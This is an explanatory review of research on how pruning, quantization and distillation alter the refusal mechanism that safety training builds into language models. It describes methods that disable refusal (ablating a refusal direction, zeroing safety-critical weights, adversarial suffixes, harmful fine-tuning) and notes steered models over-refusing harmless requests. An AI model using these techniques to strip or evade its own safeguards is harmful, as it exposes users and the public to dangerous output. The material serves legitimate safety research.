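# How pruning and distillation change the internal encoding of safety training

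## What safety training, pruning, quantization and distillation do to a model

Model compression makes a neural network smaller or reduces the resources needed to run it. The three main methods for large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are pruning, which deletes parts of a network; quantization, which stores its numbers with fewer bits; and distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a large one. Developers use these methods, often in combination, to fit models into the memory of phones, laptops and company servers.

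Most chat models have had safety training, which teaches them, among other things, to refuse requests for help with harmful acts. A compressed model usually still refuses, at least some of the time. It is harder to find out whether it refuses by the same internal mechanism as the large model, by a damaged or relocated copy, or by something new. This matters because a model that refuses by a different mechanism may pass ordinary tests but stop refusing under attacks or retraining that the large model would have withstood.

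### Inside a transformer

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Nearly all such models are transformers, stacks of a few dozen similar layers. For every token the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream, and each layer adds something to it. Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, write the work of one layer as two additions:

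x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attn(x₁, …, xᵢ)

xᵢ′ = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the vector of token i when it enters the layer, and xᵢ′ is the vector when it leaves. The attention step uses several heads in parallel, each copying information from earlier tokens into the current one, so the vector at the end of a request can reflect the whole request. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network that processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities.

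A model's weights are the numbers that stay fixed once training ends, and its activations are the vectors that change with every text. Pruning and quantization act mainly on weights, while most tests of a mechanism read or edit activations.

### What safety training changes

A pretrained model continues any text, harmful or harmless. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Meta's model card *LLaMA 3.2 1B* lists several rounds of three steps for Llama 3.2, a family whose smallest models have 1 and 3 billion parameters. The steps are supervised fine-tuning on example answers, rejection sampling (generating several answers and keeping the best for training), and direct preference optimization, which makes the better answer of a pair more probable than the worse one. The safety data included adversarial and borderline prompts.

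All of these steps adjust the model's existing weights, so refusal shares weights with grammar and arithmetic. There is no separate refusal module that a compression method could leave unchanged.

Safety training also shapes tone, honesty and the handling of sensitive subjects. Researchers study refusal the most because it is easy to provoke and count, and because they have found that one direction in the residual stream controls much of it. Models can also over-refuse, turning down harmless requests.

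### Pruning

Pruning sets weights to zero or deletes whole components. The simplest rule, magnitude pruning, removes the weights closest to zero. It worked well on older, smaller networks and works badly on large language models, for a reason that Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, explain with the model's inputs. A few activation values in large models are about 100 times larger than the rest, so a tiny weight on one of them can matter more than a big weight elsewhere. Their method, Wanda, therefore multiplies the two:

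Sᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ‖

Wᵢⱼ is the weight from input j to output i. ‖Xⱼ‖ is the norm of input j, which is the square root of the sum of its squared values over a set of sample texts called the calibration data.

Wanda prunes a model without retraining. It scores each weight by multiplying the weight's magnitude by the norm of its input, then removes the lowest-scoring weights for each output. For example, a weight of 0.1 on an input of norm 8 scores 0.8, and a weight of 0.5 on an input of norm 1 scores 0.5. If one had to be removed, magnitude pruning would remove the 0.1, but Wanda would remove the 0.5 because that disturbs the output less. When Sun and colleagues zeroed half the weights of LLaMA-7B, mean accuracy on seven tasks fell from 60.0% to 54.2% with Wanda and to 46.9% with magnitude pruning. On the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, accuracy with Wanda fell only from 67.1% to 67.0%.

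The calibration data consisted of 128 passages of ordinary web text. If an input is active mainly when a request is harmful, its norm on ordinary text is small, and the formula gives every weight attached to it a low score. This is a reason to expect that pruning could damage refusal while leaving general ability intact, though experiments are needed to show how often this happens.

Scattered zeros speed up a model only on hardware that can skip them. Structured pruning removes whole blocks instead. *Ministral 3* (Mistral AI, 2026) describes shrinking a 24-billion-parameter model to 14, 8 and 3 billion parameters. Mistral dropped the layers whose output was smallest relative to their input, cut the least active MLP units, and narrowed the residual stream, which has 5,120 numbers per token in the 14B model and 3,072 in the 3B. Narrowing makes mechanisms harder to compare across models, because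 a direction found in the wider model must be mapped to the narrower model's dimensions before it can be used there.

### Quantization

Quantization replaces precise numbers with a small set of allowed values. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLMs in the Wild*, give the usual formula:

q = clip(round(x / S) + Z, q_min, q_max)

S is a scale, Z is an offset, and clip limits the result to the available range. To use the stored integer q, the computer converts it back to S · (q − Z).

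Suppose the vector (0.62, −0.31, 0.04, 1.20) is quantized to 4-bit integers, which run from −8 to 7, with S = 0.1 and Z = 0. Dividing by S and rounding gives 6, −3, 0 and 12, but 12 is out of range and becomes 7. The vector converts back to (0.6, −0.3, 0, 0.7), so the largest entry has lost almost half its size. With S = 0.2 the result is (0.6, −0.4, 0, 1.2), which preserves the largest entry but represents −0.31 less accurately. Because an outlier reduces the precision of every number that shares its scale, practical schemes use many scales. In Llama 3.2, Meta gives each group of 32 weights its own scale.

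Quantization does a different kind of damage from pruning. Wanda leaves the surviving weights unchanged, while quantization moves nearly all of them a little. Quantization also prunes slightly, as with the 0.04 above. Huang and colleagues argue that these small errors can combine with an attacker's deliberate disturbance and grow from layer to layer. This is plausible, but the size of the effect depends on the model and the number of bits.

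Post-training quantization rounds the weights of a finished model. Quantization-aware training keeps training the model while simulating the rounding, so that the weights adapt to it. Because this training also uses new examples, any change in the model's refusals may come from those examples rather than from the rounding.

### Distillation

Distillation needs a teacher and a student. In Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, the student minimizes a weighted average of two terms, which in current notation is roughly

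L = α · CE(correct answer, student) + (1 − α) · T² · KL(teacher ‖ student)

CE, the cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the student gives to the correct answer. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. It is the sum of p · ln(p/q) over all possible answers, where p is the teacher's probability and q is the student's. The temperature T divides the logits before softmax in both models, which flattens the probabilities and raises the small ones. The factor T² keeps the two terms in balance when T changes. The 2015 paper uses cross-entropy in the second term as well, which differs from KL only by a quantity that doesn't depend on the student. The best results generally came with a low weight on the term for the correct answers.

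A language model's possible answers are the possible next tokens, and *Gemma 2* (2024), Google's report on an earlier family of small models, applies the teacher's term at each token. Suppose that after a harmful request the teacher gives 90% to "Sorry" and 10% to "Sure", while the student gives them 60% and 40%. At T = 1 the divergence is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.365 − 0.139 = 0.226. Training lowers this number by pushing the student toward "Sorry". The loss has no term for layers, heads or directions, so the student can use any internal computation that produces the teacher's probabilities.

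In off-policy distillation, the student trains on existing texts, often the teacher's answers. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the texts and the teacher only scores each token, so training corrects the mistakes the student actually makes.

### Copied weights and copied outputs

Pruning and quantization start from the original model's weights, so they begin with whatever mechanism produced refusals and may damage some or all of it. Distillation on its own transfers only what can be learned from the original model's outputs. Hinton and colleagues saw this as the point of the method. They wrote that people tend to identify a network's knowledge with its parameter values, and proposed thinking of it instead as a mapping from inputs to outputs, which a network of a different shape can also learn.

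A teacher's outputs can convey a surprising amount, though. Hinton and colleagues trained a student to recognize handwritten digits after removing every 3 from its training images. Once they corrected one bias value, the student still recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities the teacher assigned to "3" for images of other digits.

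Many real models combine pruning and distillation. A developer prunes a large model, then tries to repair the damage by training the pruned model to match the original's outputs. A mechanism in the resulting model could come from the weights it kept or from this training.

### Counting refusals

The standard measure of behavior is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing. The requests may be stated plainly, or an attacker may disguise them, append a string of characters that tends to prevent refusals, or change how the model's output words are selected.

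Chhabra and Khalili gave 100 plain harmful requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat and to compressed versions of it. The original answered 16, a version with half its weights removed using Wanda answered 17, and a version with half removed using magnitude pruning answered 60. The requests lacked the instruction markers that normally surround a user's message, which may be why even the original answered so many.

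One extra success in 100 prompts is too small a difference to distinguish the Wanda model from the original. The standard error of a rate p measured on n prompts is √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.16 and n = 100, this is √(0.16 × 0.84/100) = 0.037, so the 95% confidence interval (±1.96 standard errors) is about 9% to 23%, which includes 17%. The magnitude-pruned model is clearly different, with an interval of about 50% to 70%. The formula fails near zero. A model that refuses all 100 requests could still, at the same level of confidence, answer up to 3% of similar ones. Comparing individual prompts also helps, because totals of 16 and 17 could mean that one answer changed or that the two models failed on entirely different requests.

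The interval covers only random variation in which prompts were sampled, and grading adds errors of its own. Chhabra and Khalili use phrase-matching, which counts an answer as a refusal if it contains a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "I am sorry". An answer that apologizes and then complies therefore counts as a refusal, while gibberish counts as a successful attack. Gibberish is a problem with compressed models because heavy pruning can damage a model's ability to produce coherent text as well as its refusals. Some of those 60 successes may be gibberish. One remedy is to add a third category. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports "invalid" answers separately. For the undistilled Llama-2-13B-Chat, 17.9% of answers were invalid and 3.2% were successful attacks.

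The alternative to phrase-matching is a judge, another language model that classifies the text. Judges handle odd wording better but also make mistakes. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026), the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 4.8% of harmless prompts, and the 1-billion version wrongly flagged 11.5%. With error rates like these, a difference of two or three points between models is weak evidence that the models differ.

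### Four things that can happen to the mechanism

Attack success measures how often a model refuses, but not how it does so. To compare models internally, researchers use the refusal direction, which is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and on harmless requests. The projection gap is the distance between the two kinds of request along that direction.

| Outcome | What it means | Evidence that would point to it |
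| --- | --- | --- |
| Kept | The original mechanism works as before | Removing the original's refusal direction from the compressed model stops its refusals, and the projection gap is about as wide as it was |
| Weakened | The same mechanism with less force | Removing the direction still stops refusals, but the gap is narrower and more attacks succeed; strengthening the direction brings refusals back |
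| Moved | The same kind of mechanism at another layer or token | A direction computed afresh in the compressed model controls refusal, but from a different place |
| Rebuilt | Other components now do the work | Disabling the counterparts of the original's components leaves refusals standing, and disabling others stops them |

These outcomes can overlap, since a mechanism can be both weaker and in a new place. The first three are likely when weights are copied, while distillation could produce any of the four. There is some evidence of rebuilding in skills other than refusal. Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, found that student models reorganized, merged or dropped parts of their teachers' mechanisms and often relied on fewer components.

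Behavior is a poor guide to which outcome has occurred. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) compares several ways to distill safety into the same 1.7-billion-parameter student. Two of the students had average attack success rates of 1.78% and 0.31%, as good as the best method in the comparison. After further fine-tuning, their rates rose to 15.82% and 15.47%, while the rate for the student from the best method stayed lower than either. The students differed internally in a way the first test did not detect, but the difference cannot be identified from attack success rates.

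A model can also become easier to attack even when its refusal direction stays in place. Chhabra and Khalili pruned Llama-3-8B-Instruct with Wanda, using calibration data with no safety-related prompts. The refusal direction stayed at the same layer and token position, but the success rate of attacks with an added suffix rose from 1% to 13%.

### How makers produce small models

Released small models are rarely made in a single compression step. According to *Llama 3.2* (2024), Meta made the 1B and 3B models by structured pruning of Llama 3.1 8B in a single pass. It then distilled the 8B and 70B models into them during pretraining, using the larger models' logits as targets for each token. Meta then ran several rounds of alignment, with the same safety measures it had used for the larger Llama 3 models. The 1B chat model's refusals therefore probably come more from its own safety training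 than from anything that survived the pruning.

One quantized version went through two more rounds of supervised fine-tuning and then preference optimization, which took about 1,300 GPU hours for the 1B model. The other had no new alignment training and took 1.7 GPU hours, with passages from Wikipedia as calibration data. Meta states in *Model Cards & Prompt formats* that the quantized models have "the same levels of trust and safety" as the rest of the collection because it trained and evaluated them with its own data and tools. The benchmark tables in the model card compare the versions on knowledge, mathematics, tool use and several languages, but don't include refusal rates.

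More recent families follow a similar order. For *Ministral 3*, Mistral AI alternated pruning and distillation, using the KL term alone because that worked better than mixing in the correct answers. Post-training came next, with a stronger teacher, Mistral Medium 3, and then preference optimization. The report describes no separate safety stage. It does mention that a post-trained teacher worked better during the student's pretraining than a base model did, and such a teacher could pass on refusals early. Gemma 3 was pretrained with distillation (*Gemma 3 Technical Report*, 2025). Google's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes similar pretraining, and then safety measures during training. Google also offers versions with quantization-aware training, which cut the smallest model from 4.6 to 0.8 gigabytes.

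One reason makers do so much extra training is that abilities lost to pruning can be hard to recover. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) tested a public model with half its layers removed. Even after distillation on about 94 billion tokens, the model kept only 49% of its original score on school mathematics.

Alibaba's Qwen3 is the main counterexample. Its largest models went through four stages of post-training. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), six smaller models, from 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, skipped those stages and learned from the large models' outputs, first off-policy and then on-policy, using a tenth of the GPU hours. If these smaller models refuse requests, they most likely learned to do so from their teachers. The later *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same two phases followed by reinforcement learning, which again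 makes the source of any refusals harder to identify.

Most released small models are therefore poorly suited to studying how compression affects refusal, because a difference in refusal between the 8B and 1B Llama could come from the pruning, the distillation or the new safety data. Chhabra and Khalili avoid this problem by compressing finished chat models themselves. They also exclude quantization-aware training because the fine-tuning it often involves can itself change a model's safety.

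## Finding the part of a model that produces refusals

Judging whether a compressed model still refuses by the original mechanism requires knowing where that mechanism is in the original model. Researchers have looked for a direction in the activations that separates harmful from harmless requests, and for the individual weights the model needs to refuse.

### The refusal direction

The method that most later work builds on comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through a chat model and recorded the residual stream. For each layer l and token position i, they averaged the vectors of each group and subtracted one average from the other:

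rᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ = mean of xᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ over harmful requests − mean of xᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ over harmless requests

Averaging cancels much of what varies within a group, such as the topic of each request, and leaves what differs between the groups. Dividing r by its length gives the unit vector r̂, which keeps only the direction.

Suppose the residual stream had three numbers per token, where real models have thousands. Two harmful requests produce (5, 0, 5) and (3, 2, 5), with mean (4, 1, 5). Two harmless requests produce (0, 3, 1) and (2, −1, 1), with mean (1, 1, 1). Subtracting the harmless mean from the harmful mean gives r = (3, 0, 4). Its length is √(9 + 16) = 5, so r̂ = (0.6, 0, 0.8). The dot product of an activation with r̂ gives its position along the direction. The harmful requests lie at 7 and 5.8, and the harmless ones at 0.8 and 2. The averages are 6.4 and 1.4, so the projection gap is 5, which equals the length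 of r. The second number varies between requests, but its average is the same in both groups, so the second component of r is 0 and that number doesn't affect the projection.

The formula gives one vector for every layer and token position, so researchers have to choose among them. Chat software wraps each request in a template, and Arditi and colleagues took their candidates from the few template tokens that follow the user's last word. *COSMIC* (2025), a later method for picking refusal directions, uses the same positions because activations there contain less of the request's subject matter and occur as the model prepares its first output token.

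Llama-3-8B-Instruct has 32 layers and five template tokens after the request, which makes 160 candidates. Arditi and colleagues tried each candidate on 32 more harmful and 32 more harmless instructions. They measured the log-odds of refusal, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the answer opens with a token typical of that model's refusals, such as the "I" of "I cannot". They chose the vector whose removal lowered the log-odds most on harmful requests, subject to three conditions:

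- Adding the vector had to raise the average log-odds on harmless requests above zero.
- Removing it had to leave the model's output on harmless requests almost unchanged, with a KL divergence below 0.1.
- It had to come from the first 80% of the layers, because a vector near the end might do no more than block the word "I".

This procedure picked layer 12 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, at the token that closes the user's turn. It picked layer 14 of 32 for Llama-2-7B, at the last token, and layer 62 of 80 for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen.

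### Removing the direction and adding it

A direction can separate harmful from harmless requests without affecting whether the model refuses, since the two groups also differ in other ways, such as vocabulary and tone. The method therefore needs causal tests.

Directional ablation tests whether the direction is necessary. At every layer and every token, the researcher subtracts the part of the activation that lies along r̂:

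x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

In the example, the harmful request (5, 0, 5) has position 7 along r̂, so the subtraction removes 7 · (0.6, 0, 0.8) = (4.2, 0, 5.6) and leaves (0.8, 0, −0.6). The harmless request (2, −1, 1) becomes (0.8, −1, −0.6). Both requests now have position zero along r̂ and differ only in the second number. If the model answers harmful requests after this subtraction, its refusals depended on the direction r̂.

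Activation addition tests whether the direction is sufficient. The researcher adds r to the activations of a harmless request at the layer r came from. Here (2, −1, 1) + (3, 0, 4) = (5, −1, 5), which lies at 7 along the direction, the same position as the first harmful request. If the model now refuses, the direction can produce a refusal without a harmful request.

Arditi and colleagues tested removing and adding the direction in 13 chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. With the direction removed, they refused far fewer and produced harmful text. With the direction added, they also refused harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list the benefits of yoga, with the explanation that yoga could be dangerous.

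The evidence that adding the vector is sufficient to cause refusal is much stronger in some models than in others. During selection, adding it raised the average log-odds of refusal on harmless requests to 7.7 in Llama-3-8B, a probability above 99.9%. In Llama-3-70B, the log-odds reached only 0.13, or about 53%, which barely meets the selection condition.

Necessity has exceptions as well. On 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the attack success rates depended heavily on the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation:

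| Model | Unmodified, default system prompt | Direction removed, default system prompt | Direction removed, no system prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Llama-2's default prompt contains explicit safety rules, but these don't explain the whole difference, since giving the same prompt to the edited Qwen 7B lowered its rate only from 79.2% to 75.5%. Llama-2 seems able to refuse harmful requests without using the extracted direction.

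General ability hardly changed. Scores on benchmarks other than TruthfulQA fell by less than one point on average. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common falsehoods, fell in every model, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. Some of its questions concern conspiracies and stereotypes, which are similar to the topics models refuse to discuss.

Arditi and colleagues also traced which attention heads write to the refusal direction in Qwen 1.8B. They picked the eight heads that contributed most on harmful requests, then appended a string of characters that prevents refusal. The heads shifted their attention from the request to the added string, and their contribution dropped sharply. The test covered only one string in one small model, but it suggests that compression could weaken refusal by damaging the heads that write to the direction, even if later layers still respond to it normally.

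### More than one direction

Arditi and colleagues described their result as an existence proof and expected that better methods for extracting directions would follow. Later studies developed such methods and found more directions.

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) trained a refusal direction instead of computing it by averaging activations. They started from a random vector and adjusted it until it passed both causal tests with little effect on answers to harmless requests. The trained directions lowered TruthfulQA scores about 40% less than the averaged ones, so part of the earlier loss came from imprecision in the averaged direction.

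They then trained several perpendicular vectors at once, requiring that every mixture with non-negative weights also control refusal. These mixtures form a cone. The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. Within Qwen 2.5, larger models supported cones with more dimensions, perhaps because their residual streams are wider. If so, pruning that narrows the residual stream could leave fewer usable refusal directions.

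Two perpendicular directions can belong to the same mechanism. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one direction, a perpendicular one also became weaker in later layers, because those layers compute new values from everything they receive. They therefore set a stricter standard, requiring that removing either direction leave the other's strength unchanged at every layer. Several directions met this standard. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of them together produced more successful attacks than removing the difference-in-means direction.

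These mechanisms may be less distinct than they seem. The researchers trained every new direction to reproduce answers they had generated with the original difference-in-means direction, so all the directions were trained toward the same behavior. Changing a trained direction might also affect refusal even if the model never uses that direction in practice. However, when the researchers optimized text suffixes to suppress one of the independent directions, the suffixes got past refusal 36% of the time, about as often as removing that direction did.

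A model may refuse because a request is dangerous, because a question is incomplete, or because it has no body and can't taste food. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, computed a direction for each of 11 categories of refusal. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In Gemma-2-9B, most pairs scored 0.4 to 0.6, and the safety categories were closer to each other than to the rest. Yet adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect, raising refusals of harmful and harmless requests together. The wording of the refusals varied by direction, from moral disapproval to a curt expression of confusion.

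Removing the direction gave less uniform results. On the same set of prompts that the models normally refused, removing the direction computed from the main safety category turned only 2% to 14% of refusals into answers, depending on the model. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories turned 70% to 87% of refusals into answers.

Joad and colleagues explain the pattern with sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to represent activations as combinations of a few interpretable features. They found a small set of features that was active across the refusal categories and a larger set that was specific to particular topics or styles. Different refusal directions would then be different mixtures of largely the same features. Changing the prompts alone can produce a different direction, so comparisons between an original model and its compressed version should use the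 same prompts for both. Newer methods such as *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) treat refusal as multi-dimensional from the start and keep difference-in-means as a baseline.

### Recognizing harm and deciding to refuse

Arditi and colleagues did not settle whether their direction represents refusal itself or the harm or danger that usually leads to it. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately.

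One study compared a model's internal representations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, including the template. The most informative cases were the model's mistakes, where it accepted harmful requests or refused harmless ones. The representations of accepted harmful requests resembled those of other harmful requests at the end of the instruction, but resembled those of other accepted requests at the end of the prompt. The first position therefore seems to reflect whether a request is harmful, and the second whether the model will refuse it.

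*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* acknowledges another possible explanation for this pattern, that the model may have misclassified those requests by the time it reached the last token. To rule this out, Zhao and colleagues appended a question about whether the prompt could cause harm, with "Certainly" or "No" as the answer. Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", although it makes models refuse when the request appears without the question.

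The same work found that deleting the template tokens after the instruction greatly reduces refusals. This supports the suspicion that missing template tokens explain why even the uncompressed Llama-2 answered so many requests in Chhabra and Khalili's test.

Some jailbreaks (prompts written to get past refusal) lower the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal high. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests also barely changes the harmfulness signal. *HARC* (2026) reports a similar separation in five model families. In Llama-3.1-8B, the harmfulness and refusal directions diverge most in the late layers. A compressed model could therefore still recognize harmful requests but lose the link between that recognition and refusal. Testing only the refusal direction would not distinguish this from losing the recognition as well.

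### Weights that support refusal

The second way of locating refusal assigns a score to each weight. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, borrowed their scores from pruning. Their main one estimates how much the model's loss on a given answer would change if a weight became zero:

I(W) = |W · ∂L/∂W|, with L = −ln p(answer | prompt)

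The derivative ∂L/∂W measures how fast the loss changes as a weight changes, and multiplying it by the weight gives a linear estimate of how deleting the weight would affect the loss. Wei and colleagues averaged this score separately over refusals of harmful requests and answers to ordinary instructions. For example, a weight of 0.5 with an average derivative of 0.02 on refusals and 0.0001 on ordinary answers scores 0.01 and 0.00005, so it is important for safety but nearly irrelevant to ordinary answers. Wei and colleagues called weights safety-critical if they ranked high on the refusal score but were not among the top weights for ordinary answers.

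In Llama-2-7B-chat, these weights made up about 3% of the total. Zeroing them raised the attack success rate from 0 to over 90%, while average accuracy on six general tasks stayed above 50%, compared with 58% for the intact model. Removing the weights with the highest safety scores, without excluding those that ordinary answers also needed, lowered accuracy to about 35%. Refusal thus depends largely on ordinary language ability, and the 3% is only the part that can be separated from it. The 13-billion-parameter version behaved similarly, but the study covered no models outside the Llama-2 family.

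Two further results limit what one can conclude from such a map. Wei and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the output of each attention head. More than half the heads distinguished harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy, yet removing the best-scoring heads damaged safety less selectively than removing the 3% of weights. A component can therefore contain information about harm without being important for refusal. Wei and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on 100 ordinary examples, which raised its attack success rate to 94%. Freezing the roughly two-thirds of weights with the highest safety scores lowered this only to 89%, apparently because changing the remaining weights was enough to bypass the frozen ones.

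### Weights that support harmful answers

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism, Shared Across Harm Types*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of score to study what a model does once refusal has failed. They scored weights on harmful answers instead of refusals and kept the sign of the score to pick out weights that help produce such answers. As before, they excluded weights that matter for ordinary tasks.

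The resulting set contained 0.0005% to 0.001% of all parameters, or 40,000 to 80,000 weights in an 8-billion-parameter model. By comparison, 3% of a 7-billion-parameter model is about 210 million weights. Zeroing the small set sharply reduced harmful answers under several jailbreaks in Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen2.5 models. The models kept most of their general ability, but they followed instructions less well and refused more harmless requests. When the researchers also disabled refusal, the pruned models often responded to harmful requests with incoherent text. Zeroing the next-ranked weights or a random set of similar magnitude didn't reproduce the effect.

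Weights chosen from answers about malware also mattered for hate speech and instructions for physical harm, so different kinds of harmful answers rely on some of the same weights. These weights were more clearly separated from those for ordinary abilities in safety-trained models than in pretrained ones. Across successive checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, this separation extended beyond refusal only from the direct preference optimization stage onward.

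Wei and colleagues identified weights that help the model refuse, and removing them makes it comply. The weights that Orgad and colleagues identified instead help it write the harmful answer, so without them it can't comply properly even when nothing makes it refuse. When Orgad and colleagues impaired either ability, the other survived. Refusal depended on a few neighboring layers, while writing harmful answers used weights spread across many more, so deleting a block of layers might damage the two abilities very differently.

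This makes attack success rates harder to interpret after compression. Removing refusal weights raises the rate, but removing the weights that generate harmful content lowers it. A pruned model could therefore score as safe because it writes harmful answers badly. In the models that Orgad and colleagues pruned, fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored the ability to write such answers.

Neither set of weights is a complete mechanism. Orgad and colleagues claim only that theirs is necessary, since a model with no other weights would produce nothing. They also cite Ponkshe and colleagues (2026), who found no cleanly separable safety subspaces in the weights. Both results can hold, because a few individual weights may be separable even if no broad set of directions in weight space is specific to safety.

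### Does ordinary pruning remove the safety weights?

If so few weights support refusal, a method such as Wanda, which scores weights on ordinary text, is more likely to rank them low and delete them, but the 3% result doesn't establish that it does. Wei and colleagues excluded only the weights most important for general ability, roughly the top 5% in their best settings. Pruning half the model keeps the top 50%, so a safety weight ranked between 5% and 50% would survive. If the safety weights were spread evenly over the lower 95% of the ranking, pruning would delete 50/95, or 53%, of them, hardly more than the 50% it deletes overall. The danger is serious only if safety weights cluster near the bottom of the ranking, which the definition of a safety weight doesn't require.

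Zeroing a well-chosen 3% of Llama-2-7B-chat's weights nearly eliminates refusal. Yet when Chhabra and Khalili removed half of the model's weights with the pruning method Wanda, it answered hardly any more plain harmful requests than before. Wanda must have spared enough of the refusal mechanism for it to keep working on such requests. Damage may appear earlier under attack. Wei and colleagues found that removing less than 1% of the weights, chosen for their role in safety, made the model vulnerable to adversarial suffixes and altered decoding.

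The most direct evidence that pruning deletes weights needed for safety comes from models that process images as well as text. In *Hierarchical Safety Realignment*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2025) removed half the weights of six such models with Wanda, and attack success rose in all six, by 2.8 to 15.5 percentage points. They then restored a few of the deleted weights that scored high for safety. In Qwen2.5-VL, pruning had raised attack success from 1.9% to 14.5%. Restoring about two of every million deleted weights lowered it to 11.0%, reversing 27% of the increase. Across the six models, the share reversed ranged from 15% to 104%, though the highest figure comes from a model whose attack success had risen by only 2.9 points, so small fluctuations could account for much of it.

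These experiments show that pruning weights by their general usefulness can delete weights that matter for safety, and that a very small number of those weights can account for part of the damage. The broader claim, that such pruning deletes safety weights at a higher rate than other weights, has been argued but not tested. Testing it would require comparing the share of high-scoring safety weights that a pruning method deletes with the share of all weights it deletes.

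## Comparing the inside of a compressed model with the original

Once researchers have located a refusal direction or a set of safety weights in the original model, they can look for its counterpart in the compressed one. They can compare the two models number by number if the compressed model inherited the original's weights, but if it learned only from the original's outputs, they have to match parts of the two models by what those parts do.

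### Shared and unshared coordinates

Cosine similarity between directions in two models is meaningful only if the models share coordinates, so that the 500th number in the residual stream, for example, plays the same role in both. Pruned and quantized models share coordinates with the original if the residual stream keeps its full width, because each remaining weight still reads from and writes to the same positions. A cosine near 1 between the original model's refusal direction and the pruned model's is therefore good evidence that the direction hasn't changed.

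A model trained from scratch need not arrange the numbers in its residual stream the way the original does. In the earlier example, the refusal direction was r = (3, 0, 4). Suppose a second model has every number in the residual stream moved one place to the right, with the last number moved to the front and the weights rearranged to fit. It performs the same computation and gives the same outputs, but its refusal direction is (4, 3, 0). The cosine between the two directions is (3·4 + 0·3 + 4·0)/(5·5) = 0.48. With thousands of numbers, a random rearrangement would usually bring the cosine close to zero.

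A low cosine similarity between the internal vectors of a teacher and an independently trained student is not evidence that they refuse in different ways. If the teacher represents each token with 3,584 numbers and the student uses 1,536, the cosine is undefined.

Some distilled students share coordinates with their teachers. DistilGPT-2, a student of OpenAI's early model GPT-2, has the same width as its teacher and began training with copies of about every other GPT-2 layer. Cosines between the two models' activations have some meaning, but only if researchers pair the right layers. *What Survives Distillation?* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026) reports an average cosine of 0.39 between late-layer activations when layers are paired by number, and 0.97 when they are paired by relative depth.

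Another method, centered kernel alignment (CKA), doesn't need shared coordinates. It measures how similar each model's activations are for every pair of texts, then compares those similarities between the two models. Rotating or reordering the coordinates doesn't change the result, and the two layers can have different widths. However, CKA covers everything a layer represents, while refusal may depend on a single direction among thousands, so two models could score close to 1, the maximum, even if only one of them could refuse.

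### Why researchers must repeat the causal tests

Researchers can also extract a new refusal direction from the compressed model. The difference-in-means formula will almost always produce one, even if the model doesn't distinguish harmful from harmless requests, because two averages are almost never exactly equal. Suppose a model makes no such distinction, and each of the 4,096 numbers in its residual stream varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. With 128 requests per group, each entry of the difference, r, has a standard deviation of √(2/128) = 0.125, so r has a length of about 0.125 × √4096 = 8. The two groups would therefore lie about eight standard deviations apart along r on the requests used to compute it, but the gap would be about zero on new requests.

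Measuring the gap on new requests exposes this error, but even a real gap may not reflect refusal, because the two groups of requests also differ in other ways. Researchers therefore have to repeat the removal and addition tests in the compressed model. If the two models share coordinates, researchers can also remove the original's direction from the compressed model to test whether it still uses the old mechanism.

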